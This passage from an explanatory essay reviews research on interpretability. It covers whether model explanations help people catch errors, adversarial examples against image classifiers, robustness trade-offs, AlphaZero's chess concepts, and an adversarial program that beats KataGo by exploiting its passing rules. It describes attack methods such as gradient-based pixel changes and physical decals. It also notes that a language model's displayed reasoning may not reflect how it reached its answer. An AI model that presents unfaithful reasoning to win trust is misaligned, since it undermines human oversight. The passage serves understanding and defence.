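The researchers had expected people who saw the workings to be better at catching mistakes. The third experiment gave them a clue to why they were not. This time 1,000 new participants estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they knew that there would be a model, and then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the model with a quantity called weight of advice:

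weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Here u₁ is the person's first estimate, u₂ is the revised one and m is the model's prediction. Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and moves to $1.1 million has a weight of advice of 0.25. People with the visible two-fact model gave its advice about as much weight as people with the hidden eight-fact model gave theirs. But people who saw the workings no longer did worse on the odd apartments.

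Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons for the change. One is information overload. People busy with the model's numbers may not notice that an apartment has more bathrooms than bedrooms, while people who have already priced it themselves have had a chance to notice. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen or given. In the first two experiments, people's guesses of the model's prediction were still on the screen when they gave their own estimates. People who understood the model guessed, correctly, that it would predict a high price. People who could not see its workings wrongly assumed that it would allow for the strange layout, so the guess in front of them was lower.

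The fourth experiment separated these explanations. Its 800 participants used the two-fact model and didn't have to guess its predictions, which removed that source of anchoring. Half of them saw a red message warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who didn't get the message, those who saw the model's workings again stayed closer to its inflated price. Participants who got the message did better whether or not they saw the workings, and the difference between those two groups was small enough to be due to chance.

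This is good evidence that people had failed to notice the layout, but weaker evidence that too much information was the reason. The screen shows very few numbers for a model with two inputs, and the researchers didn't measure what people paid attention to. Seeing the sum might also discourage people from looking further, because it seems to account for the price.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

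People can give a warning like the one about the bathrooms only if they already know what is odd about a case. People checking an opaque image model may not know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in training images and tested whether after-the-fact explanations would reveal them. For example, they put a hospital tag on every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty and trained a network to judge the age of the bones. They trained other networks on images with stripes or a blurred background.

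To confirm that a network relied on its shortcut, the researchers added the tag to images that it had not called pre-puberty and counted how many it now did:

spurious score = P(answer is "pre-puberty" with the tag | answer was something else without it)

They counted a network as faulty if the score was above 0.85, and as sound if it was below 0.1 for every shortcut. They then used six methods to explain both kinds of network and compared the explanations. Four of the methods produce heatmaps. The fifth, TCAV, measures how much a network's answer depends on a concept the user names, such as "stripes". The sixth ranks the training images by their influence on an answer.

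When the researchers gave the faulty bone-age network X-rays with the tag on them, the heatmaps highlighted the tag well. They scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for visual similarity to a map that marked only the tag, where 1 is a perfect match. However, heatmaps of the good network, which ignored the tag, scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so an engineer could easily and wrongly conclude that this network relied on the tag. None of the methods reliably detected the blurred background, even when the researchers tested for it.

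An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at X-rays without one. On those, the similarity between maps from the faulty and sound networks was 0.75 for one method and 0.35 to 0.39 for the other three. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert anyone to the fault. The lower scores show that the maps did differ, but an engineer normally has no sound network to compare against, and a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture.

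In a reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Montero and colleagues (2022) argue that earlier ways of evaluating explanations had serious weaknesses and that some explanations may help to detect unsuspected shortcuts. They also call for new techniques to use the information in them. This is consistent with the difference between the maps, which a program might detect even if a person looking at only one map would not.

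Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants knew that the classifier might rely on a shortcut. The numbers below are median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
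|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Ratings should fall when the model is worse, as in Jacovi and colleagues' test for warranted trust. People given neither an explanation nor a warning trusted the sound and faulty models equally. Heatmaps and concept scores lowered the faulty model's rating by a point, a real improvement, but only to a neutral 3. Only people who had both a warning and the concept scores rejected the faulty model, and TCAV can score a shortcut only if someone has thought to name it. People who saw influential training images also rated the faulty model 3, but they gave the sound model the same rating, so their lower trust in the faulty one was no better founded.

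### Data scientists and scrambled charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000. They had planted common problems in the data. Six of the data scientists had an additive model like the one for pneumonia. The other five had an opaque model and SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a prediction among the facts used to make it.

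One of the problems imitated a clumsy way of filling in missing records. The researchers changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, which put a spike at 38 on the age graph. Only four of the 11 remarked on it. One who saw the spike wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Ten realized that a model trained on figures from 1994 might not suit the present, but only one noticed that the same type of employer appeared under three names. On average they found 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

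The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts with the names of the facts rearranged, so that the least important facts appeared to matter most. These people were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, which suggests that they were reading the charts. But the two groups rated the explanations as equally reasonable and the model as equally ready for use. Across the whole survey, about two-thirds rated the model favourably for deployment. Fewer than 6 per cent could accurately say what the scores on any of the charts meant.

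People who used the additive model read their charts more accurately and with less effort than people who used SHAP, and the scrambled charts lowered their confidence in the model more. This counts in favour of readable models over after-the-fact explanations, but both groups still thought the model was ready.

### Reasoning from a language model

Language models can show their workings in plain English, which people can read without any skill with charts. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested how seeing these workings affects people who have information the model lacks. Their 752 participants acted as hiring managers. Each applicant had a score from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit, and the right decision was determined by a formula that weighted these scores by 1, 1.2 and 1.5 respectively.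 The language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, was not given the score for personality fit, which had the largest weight.

Participants studied ten past decisions, then judged 20 applicants without the personality score and then 20 with it. They decided on each applicant, saw the model's recommendation and decided again, earning 7.5 cents for each correct decision. Before the second set, the researchers told them plainly that the model lacked the personality score. One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking, while the others saw either one line of reasoning or three.

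| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that agreed with the model, without the personality score | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Final decisions that agreed with the model, with the personality score | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from having the personality score, in percentage points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Reading the model's reasoning made people agree with it more often, whether or not they should have. In the first set, the model was more accurate than the participants, so agreeing more often helped them slightly. In the second set, the participants knew more than the model and should have overruled it more often. All the groups overruled it more than in the first set, but those that had read its reasoning did so less than the others and gained less from what they knew. Three lines of reasoning had about the same effect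 as one.

These effects are modest, since even the group with the most reasoning kept over four-fifths of the gain. The researchers had used a program to rewrite Gemini's reasoning so that every line ended at its recommendation. A rougher record, with doubts and false starts, might persuade people less. Chen and colleagues mention work by Kim and others suggesting that displayed reasoning might reduce reliance on wrong answers, and a study by Lane and others in which justifications written after the verdict hindered human oversight. A separate problem is that such text may not describe how the model really reached its answer, and here people trusted the model more even when they knew what its reasoning had left out.

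Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recommend that people make their own prediction before seeing the model's. They also suggest flagging unusual cases automatically and hiding the workings until someone asks for them. Chen's participants made their own prediction first for every applicant, but seeing the reasoning still made them defer too much.

### Whether experts with more time would do better

The apartment experiments measured whether people gave a better price than the model, not whether they could explain or repair its mistake. Participants earned $2.50 to price a series of apartments, so their situation was very different from that of an engineer who has a week to find out why a model fails. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues accept that data scientists or doctors might behave differently, and their own work is the best example. They designed the odd apartments by reading the model's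 weights and seeing that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they say this kind of debugging would have been harder with an opaque model. Seeing the weights therefore helped the researchers find the fault but made participants less likely to notice it.

Some further evidence suggests that expertise helps. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) describes ten machine-learning practitioners who mostly answered questions successfully with an explanation tool, although even experienced ones needed a good tutorial. In Kaur's survey, people with more experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. But the link between experience and doubt about the model was weak (a correlation of −0.27, where −1 would be a perfect link). One participant with four years' experience saw no warning signs in scrambled charts, while another with two months'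 experience worried about the spike in the age graph.

Kaur's data scientists were working with unfamiliar data, and the survey took about 44 minutes on average. Kaur and colleagues say that longer studies might show different behaviour. More time would let an engineer form a suspicion, test it and move on to another, as Zech's team did with the X-ray networks, but she would still need to know what to suspect. Suspecting the asthma rule took medical knowledge. Chen and colleagues warn that expertise may make a doctor trust her own judgement more, but that she may also be swayed by reasoning in the language of her profession.

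Understanding a model is therefore more useful to the people who build and repair it than to those who must quickly decide whether to accept its answer. Showing loan officers a model's workings may make them more confident without making them better at catching its errors. A bank can test whether their trust is warranted by mixing faulty recommendations with sound ones and counting how many of the faulty ones the officers overrule.

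## Image classifiers: useful patterns that people cannot see

Image networks can rely on patterns in the pixels that people cannot see, unlike the extra bathrooms in the apartment experiments, which participants overlooked but could have counted. Researchers came across these patterns through adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately changed slightly so that a network gets them wrong.

The philosopher Buckner (2020) recounts the best-known example in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*. Goodfellow and colleagues added a faint pattern that people can't see to a photograph of a panda, and a network then labelled the image a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. Such attacks also work on physical objects. Decals on a stop sign made a network classify it as a yield sign, and printed glasses made face-recognition software identify a 40-year-old man as the actress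 Milla Jovovich 87 per cent of the time.

Attackers usually find the change with backpropagation, the calculation used to train the network. They use it to work out how to adjust each pixel, rather than the weights, to increase the error, then take many small steps in that direction. A limit, written ε, keeps the total change too small to notice. In one common test, the attacker may change each of a pixel's colour values, which run from 0 to 255, by at most 8.

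Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others with different designs and training images, and even produce the same wrong label. This is evidence against what researchers first suspected, that networks had memorized random quirks of their training images, because such quirks would differ from one training set to the next.

### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the attacks work by changing real patterns that help to identify ordinary photographs. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, such as a score for how furry it looks, scaled to average zero. If there are two classes, with y = +1 for cats and y = −1 for everything else, a feature is useful when its score tends to match the label:

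E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

E is the average over all images. A feature is robustly useful if it still tends to match the label after an attacker has made the most damaging change δ from the permitted set Δ:

E[ min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

If furriness has an average match of 0.6 and the worst invisible change lowers it only to 0.5, furriness is a robust feature. A faint texture might start at 0.3 and fall to −0.4, which makes it useful but non-robust, because an attacker can turn it into evidence for the wrong class.

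Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features help with ordinary photographs. They first trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes such as dogs, frogs and trucks. For each training photograph, they picked a class at random and made changes invisible to people until the network assigned the photograph to that class. They then relabelled the photograph with that class, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "truck". Nearly all the photographs now looked mislabelled to a person. They trained a new network on only this relabelled collection and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

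The new network was right 63.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Because the researchers had picked the labels at random, the dogs and frogs visible in the training images did not help predict them. The network could have learned which features to associate with "truck" almost only from the invisible changes, yet it recognized real trucks in unaltered photographs.

The changes might have carried a trace of an ordinary, visible feature. Gabriel Goh measured this leakage and found that it could account for a small amount of the accuracy. A second version of the experiment mostly answers this concern. The researchers gave each image the label of the next class on the list, instead of a random one, so that every dog became a "frog". A network that learned from visible shapes would call real dogs frogs and score close to zero, but the network trained on these images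 scored 43.7 per cent.

| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary photographs of nine animal groups |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, every class moved to the next | 43.7% | 64.4% |

This also explains why attacks made for one network can fool another, since networks trained on similar photographs are likely to learn similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the set with shifted labels. The designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original network.

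The result makes it harder to explain an image network after training it. If the network relies partly on patterns that look like noise to people, an explanation must either include those patterns or leave out part of what produced the answer. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network only if developers change how they train it.

### One strong clue and ten thousand weak ones

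*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a simple model to show why accurate classifiers may be easy to fool. The classifier must predict a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal chance. One strong feature equals y 95 per cent of the time. There are also many weak features, each equal to a small multiple of y plus random noise.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 · y and a variance of 1. Any one of them has the right sign only about 51 per cent of the time. Averaging them cancels most of the noise, leaving a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01. When y is +1, the average has a mean of 0.03, three standard deviations above zero, so it has the right sign 99.87 per cent of the time. A classifier that uses the average is more accurate than one that uses the strong feature.

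If an attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class, the average is centred on −0.03 and still has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it is right only 0.13 per cent of the time. None of the 10,000 features looks unusual, because 0.06 is tiny compared with the noise in each. The strong feature is still right 95 per cent of the time, because an attacker would have to move it by at least 1 to change its sign.

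Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can avoid this trade-off in their model. If the strong feature indicates the correct label with probability p, a classifier with accuracy of at least 1 − δ on ordinary inputs has accuracy of at most δ · p/(1 − p) under attack. With p = 0.95, the limit is 19δ.

| Accuracy on ordinary inputs | Highest possible accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
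| 96% | 76% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.87% | 2.5% |

To exceed 95 per cent accuracy, a classifier has to use the weak features, which the attacker controls. More training data would not help, because even a classifier built with full knowledge of the probabilities would use those features.

By design, this model has no feature that is both robust and almost perfectly accurate, but photographs may have such features. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification, and that well-curated benchmarks are not enough to demonstrate one. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a case in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists but ordinary training does not find it. People seem to show that photographs can be classified both accurately and robustly, but Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than networks on some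 benchmarks, perhaps because the networks use brittle patterns that people ignore.

### Robust training and its price

The standard defence is adversarial training. Before each adjustment of the weights, the training program looks for the most damaging permitted change to each image, then trains the network on the changed image with its correct label. In symbols, it chooses the weights θ to minimize the worst-case error L:

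min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 in this way, with different limits on how much the photographs could be changed. Their ordinary network classified 92.20 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly.

| Largest change to a colour value (out of 255) | Robust network, unaltered photographs | Robust network, under attack | Ordinary network, under attack |
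|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 0.99% |
| 4 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 0.08% |
| 8 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 0.00% |

These figures are from early work on the method, but they show the pattern clearly. At the strictest setting, the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by almost 13 points, and it still misclassified more than half of the attacked ones.

Robust training also brought the networks closer to human perception. Tsipras and colleagues mapped which pixels most affected each answer. For ordinary networks the maps looked like noise, while for robust networks they followed edges and other details that people notice. They then attacked both kinds of network with much larger changes than those used in training. The images that fooled ordinary networks looked like noisy versions of the originals, while those that fooled robust networks often looked to people like the class the network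 named. This makes sense because robust training had taught the networks to ignore small changes that people ignore. The researchers call these experiments exploratory.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report that robust networks are still far from human perception. They adjusted random noise until a network classified it as, for example, a cat with more than 90 per cent confidence. They repeated this many times and measured the number of independent directions in which the resulting images varied. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and an ordinary network's "cats" varied in about 3,060 directions. Real photographs of cats varied in only 10 to 20, depending on the measure. The network's "cat" region therefore fills so much of the space of possible images that almost any photograph lies close to it, which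 would explain why a tiny change to a photograph of a dog is enough to make the network classify it as a cat.

Across 18 networks, those with smaller regions were harder to fool, but even in the most robust networks, only the few classes with the smallest regions showed signs of matching human perception. Salvatore and colleagues found the same problem in CLIP, a model that matches pictures to descriptions instead of being trained on a fixed list of labels. Its region for a string of gibberish was about as large as its region for "a photo of a bedroom". The comparison with people is rough, though, because photographs alone probably understate the range of images that people would call a cat. People also recognize cats in grainy pictures, and grain can vary at every pixel.

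### Signal, noise or artefact

If these patterns predict labels but people can't perceive them, do they belong to the world or to the network? Buckner compares this question with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Call something "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald found so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", yet nobody expects emeralds to turn blue. W. V. Quine answered that evolution shaped people to notice the similarities that helped their ancestors survive. Predicting how proteins fold didn't help those ancestors survive, so Buckner thinks a network's patterns might be a better starting point for that task than human ones.

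But Buckner warns against treating every predictive pattern as a discovery. Besides signal and noise, there are artefacts, which come from the way an instrument processes its input. A lens flare in a photograph helps show where the light is, but the flare wasn't in the scene itself. Buckner used to cycle through a forest in Germany where flickering sunlight reliably gave him a visual migraine, with a jagged shape in his vision. The shape perfectly predicted that he was in that forest, but it wasn't a feature of the forest.

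A pattern that people cannot perceive is not necessarily an artefact. Some birds, for example, have an extra type of colour receptor and can see bright contrasts in plumage that looks dull to people. Whether something is an artefact may also depend on its purpose, since a film director may add lens flares deliberately.

Buckner suggests three ways to investigate a pattern that a network has found. Engineers can look for its cause, as they did with the checkerboards in early computer-generated images, which came from a setting in the image-building step. They can check whether very different methods find the same pattern. They can also intervene. If chemists could produce a chosen protein fold by manipulating the pattern, this would be strong evidence that it is real.

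In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) in effect carried out the second check. They built training sets that contained only robust or only non-robust features, taken from networks trained on labelled images. They then trained new networks on each set by four methods. One method used labels, and the other three trained networks without labels to match altered copies of the same image, fill in hidden patches or remove added noise. The researchers scored each feature set by dividing the accuracy it gave by the accuracy from ordinary images.

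On CIFAR-10, the lowest score across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. In Ilyas's original comparison, which used only labels, the scores were almost equal, at 0.854 and 0.823. Adversarial examples also transferred well between network designs trained with labels, but poorly between training methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a particular training method.

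This is good evidence that the patterns depend on how a network learns, but weaker evidence that they aren't real. Li and colleagues use a strict definition, under which a feature is truly useful only if it helps under every method. A faint pattern that helps a network tell cats from dogs may do little to help it fill in a missing patch. They also compare non-robust features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone plants in training images so that a network links it to a label. But a backdoor works only on images that carry the mark, and Ilyas's networks correctly classified photographs with no planted mark.

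Some adversarial examples seem to be plain errors. Preetum Nakkiran constructed examples that do not exploit non-robust features, and a new network trained on them cannot learn to classify ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and distinguishes them from examples that use predictive patterns. Ilyas and colleagues accept that both kinds exist.

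*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offers a more recent explanation, based on how networks store information. It starts from the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has units by letting features share units, which researchers call superposition. Features that share units usually interfere with each other only slightly, because few are active at once, but an attacker can activate many of them together. If 500 features each add 0.002 to the score for "gibbon", the total is 1.0, which may be enough to change the answer.

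Gorton and Lewis tested this on small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They could test only the second effect in a full-sized image network, and only indirectly, because nobody has a way to adjust superposition in a real network. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) suggests that this effect occurs because non-robust features raise the error under attack and interfere heavily with other features, so adversarial training removes them.

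On this view, the changes in Ilyas's relabelled photographs were mixtures of ordinary useful features. Gorton and Lewis have evidence that superposition contributes to adversarial examples, but this explanation of the relabelling experiment is still a proposal. If it is right, a good enough tool might separate a pattern that looks like noise into familiar features and show people what the network responds to. People still couldn't recognize the pattern, even after a tool had isolated it, if it were a single feature that matches no human concept.

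### When an unseen pattern counts as knowledge

Whether a classifier is wrong to use a pattern that people cannot see depends partly on what determines the right label. People decide what counts as a picture of a panda, so a network that changes its answer when nothing visible has changed is wrong by definition. But a tissue sample is cancerous or not regardless of what people think, so a pathologist's inability to see a pattern in it is no evidence that the pattern is misleading.

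Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the relabelling experiment on five kinds of medical image. On tissue slides, a network trained only on non-robust features scored 59.24 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. The researchers then compared ordinary and robust networks on familiar images and on images they had corrupted with blur, noise, compression and changes in contrast. Each score below is the average of the accuracies for the individual classes.

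| Training and test images | Tissue slides | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, familiar images | 88.55% | 82.90% |
| Robust training, familiar images | 76.08% | 72.60% |
| Ordinary training, corrupted images | 24.89% | 27.72% |
| Robust training, corrupted images | 45.78% | 60.90% |

The ordinary networks did better on familiar images and much worse on corrupted ones. The same happened with the other kinds of image, except that robust training did not give the best result on corrupted chest X-rays. All the images were only 32 pixels wide. Training the networks to cope with the corruptions might have narrowed the gap, but the researchers didn't do this for any of them.

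The non-robust patterns may have been genuine signs of disease rather than artefacts, because blurring a picture would hide a small enough sign even though the disease itself is unchanged. Images of the same conditions from independent sources would be a better test, as they were for the X-ray networks. Mouton and colleagues say that such a test is still needed.

Patterns that people cannot see can cause errors even when nobody has altered the image. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unmodified photographs that robust networks classify more accurately than ordinary networks do, and traces the ordinary networks' mistakes to non-robust features.

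Good test results can still justify trust in a network that uses these patterns if the images keep coming from the same source and nobody gains by fooling it. A laboratory that always uses the same scanner may meet both conditions, but a face-recognition system at a border does not, because people have a motive to defeat it. In Tsipras's model, a classifier that is right 99.87 per cent of the time on randomly drawn examples would still fail under almost every attack. Players have exploited a comparable weakness in very strong Go programs.

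Adversarial training shows that engineers can repair this fault without identifying any of the patterns, as Shen would expect. They must, however, specify which changes to an image should not affect its classification. They know this for pictures of pandas, but nobody knows which invisible differences matter in tissue slides. Robust training lowered accuracy on the slides by 12 points, and some of that loss may have occurred because the classifier stopped using real signs of disease.

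## Chess and Go: strategies people did not invent

Programs play chess and Go far better than any person, sometimes with moves that experts would not have considered. In 2016, for example, the program AlphaGo surprised the Go champion Lee Sedol with its 37th move in the second game of their match. Even when a strategy looks senseless, people can soon tell from the results of games whether it works. A pathologist, by contrast, may need years to find out whether a pattern people cannot see in a tissue slide is a real sign of disease.

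### What AlphaZero learned by playing itself

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess without seeing a single human game. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, describe its two parts. One is a neural network that takes in a position z and gives two outputs:

(p, v) = f_θ(z)

Here θ is the network's weights, p gives the probability of each possible move, and v is the predicted result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The other part is a search, which plays out possible continuations and uses the network to judge the resulting positions.

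Suppose the network gives a natural knight move a probability of 60 per cent and a queen sacrifice 5 per cent. The search tries both and finds that the sacrifice leads to positions with a higher v, so it raises the sacrifice's probability to 50 per cent. AlphaZero plays whole games against itself in this way. The training program then adjusts the weights to bring p closer to the search's probabilities and v closer to the actual result. A better network improves the next search. McGrath and colleagues repeated the adjustment a million times, starting from random weights.

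McGrath and colleagues wanted to know whether AlphaZero had found any of the ideas that human players use. Conventional chess programs contain formulas for many of these ideas, such as king safety. The researchers took formulas from one such program, Stockfish, and added 116 concepts of their own. For each concept they trained a probe, a weighted sum of the activations in one layer, to predict the formula's value, and left the network unchanged. If the probe does well on the trained network but badly on the raw position and on an untrained network, the trained network has probably computed something close to the concept.

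Many human concepts passed this test. AlphaZero also came to assign the pieces values close to those in chess books, and it learned these values before it learned much about king safety. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, reached a similar view from games between early versions of AlphaZero, before he had seen the probe results.

A probe can show that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it. Imbalance, one of Stockfish's measures, could be predicted from AlphaZero's early layers but had almost no weight in AlphaZero's evaluation of positions. The human concepts also account for only part of the network. For most of these concepts, the probes stopped improving about halfway through the network's 20 blocks of layers, so the later blocks were either choosing moves or computing something outside the tested concepts. When the researchers broke the later layers'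 activations into recurring patterns, they could not explain most of the patterns.

An AI system's unfamiliar preference may be an accident of training rather than a discovery. In the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening, many experts consider two of Black's replies equally good. When McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times, two of the resulting networks gave one reply a probability of about 90 per cent, and the other two gave the other reply a probability nearly as high. Each network's strong preference probably came from chance differences in training.

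### Finding concepts that have no name

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025; preprint 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero had learned and people did not know. They used AlphaZero's own choices to find them, because ordinary probes require researchers to already have a formula for the concept.

The researchers began with positions from AlphaZero's games in which two late versions of the program chose different moves. The stronger version was rated 75 Elo points higher, so it would be expected to score about 61 per cent against the other. The differing moves are likely to involve something AlphaZero learned late in training.

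For each position, the search produces a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and others that it rejects. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal space, written as a vector c, and that the preferred line usually contains more of the concept than a rejected one. They looked for the vector that solves:

minimize ‖c‖₁, subject to c · z⁺ₜ ≥ c · z⁻ₜ at every step t

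Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the preferred and rejected lines. The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results. For example, if c is (2, 0, −1), activations of (3, 5, 1) score 5 and activations of (1, 5, 2) score 0. The norm ‖c‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of c's entries, and keeping it small leaves most of them at zero. If the plan is to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed.

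The researchers used layers with over 16,000 units each, so it is easy to find some vector that fits a few lines of play. Most of the candidate vectors were useless or already familiar, and the researchers needed two filters to remove them.

The first was whether another program could learn the concept. Schut and colleagues collected positions that fitted a vector and took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of them. They trained this student to copy the final version on some of the positions, then tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The students trained on a concept's positions improved much more, even on random positions. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

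The second filter was novelty. The researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and found the main directions in which each set of activations varied. They kept a vector only if they could always rebuild it more accurately from AlphaZero's directions than from the human ones. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining vectors, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

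The novelty score compares a concept with AlphaZero's representations of a sample of human games, so it cannot show that no player has ever had the idea. Schut and colleagues accept that the concepts may be closely related to known ones, and say that the combination of familiar elements surprised the grandmasters.

In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, where it helps control the centre. AlphaZero moved the bishop to g5 first. Black drives it away by advancing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3, the same square the grandmaster chose. The detour helps White because the pawn's advance weakens the defence of Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen, which players value at 9 points, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together, and have the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

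### Teaching four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the test. Each received puzzles for three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept at each stage. They solved one set without help, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines of play for the same puzzles, and then solved a new set based on the same concepts. Some researchers think that people will need new words for ideas like these, but Schut and colleagues did not name or describe the concepts. They relied on examples, as chess coaches often do.

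An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The published change for the fourth player is +6, which would fit 7 of 16 rather than 7 of 15. Together the players went from 13 correct answers to 24. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two.

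Only the first player's result is hard to explain by luck. If that player had learned nothing and the two sets were equally hard, all five correct answers would fall in the second set about 2 per cent of the time. The other players gained three puzzles, two and one. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (the typical chance variation in the average) of 0.12. But scores fell on two concepts and did not change on three, so the standard error across the 13 concepts must be at least 0.3. That puts the gain less than three standard errors above zero, rather than seven, which is respectable but much less certain.

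The bigger weakness is that the study had no control group of grandmasters. Schut and colleagues compared the programs they taught with programs that had studied random positions, but no grandmasters studied other difficult puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions for comparison. The players may have learned only that the natural move was usually wrong and that they should look for something odd. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility, but think it less likely with players who search for unusual ideas all the time. They call the study a proof of concept and say that a larger one is needed.

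Even so, the study is evidence that people can gain some understanding of a non-human representation. The grandmasters' comments suggest that they could follow AlphaZero's plans once they had seen them, although one called an idea "not natural". They learned to use some of the concepts, at least a little, even though no one could define them. But they were exceptionally skilled, and in chess they could check each idea by calculating what would happen next. An engineer trying to learn an idea from a network that analyzes tissue slides could not check it that way.

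### A Go program that loses to a bad player

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) set out to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Like AlphaZero, KataGo combines a neural network with search and learns by playing itself. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, and they capture a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it.

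Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's replies, but it could not see the network's weights. This is a search for weak points, like the attacks on image classifiers, except that the adversary could only make legal moves.

The first adversary won by exploiting the scoring rules. A game ends when both players pass, and under the rules used for computer Go, KataGo got no points for territory that still had enemy stones in it. The adversary left a few hopeless stones in KataGo's territory. KataGo passed as if it had won, the adversary passed too, and KataGo lost on points. This worked in 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the adversary lost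 all of its next 1,000 games.

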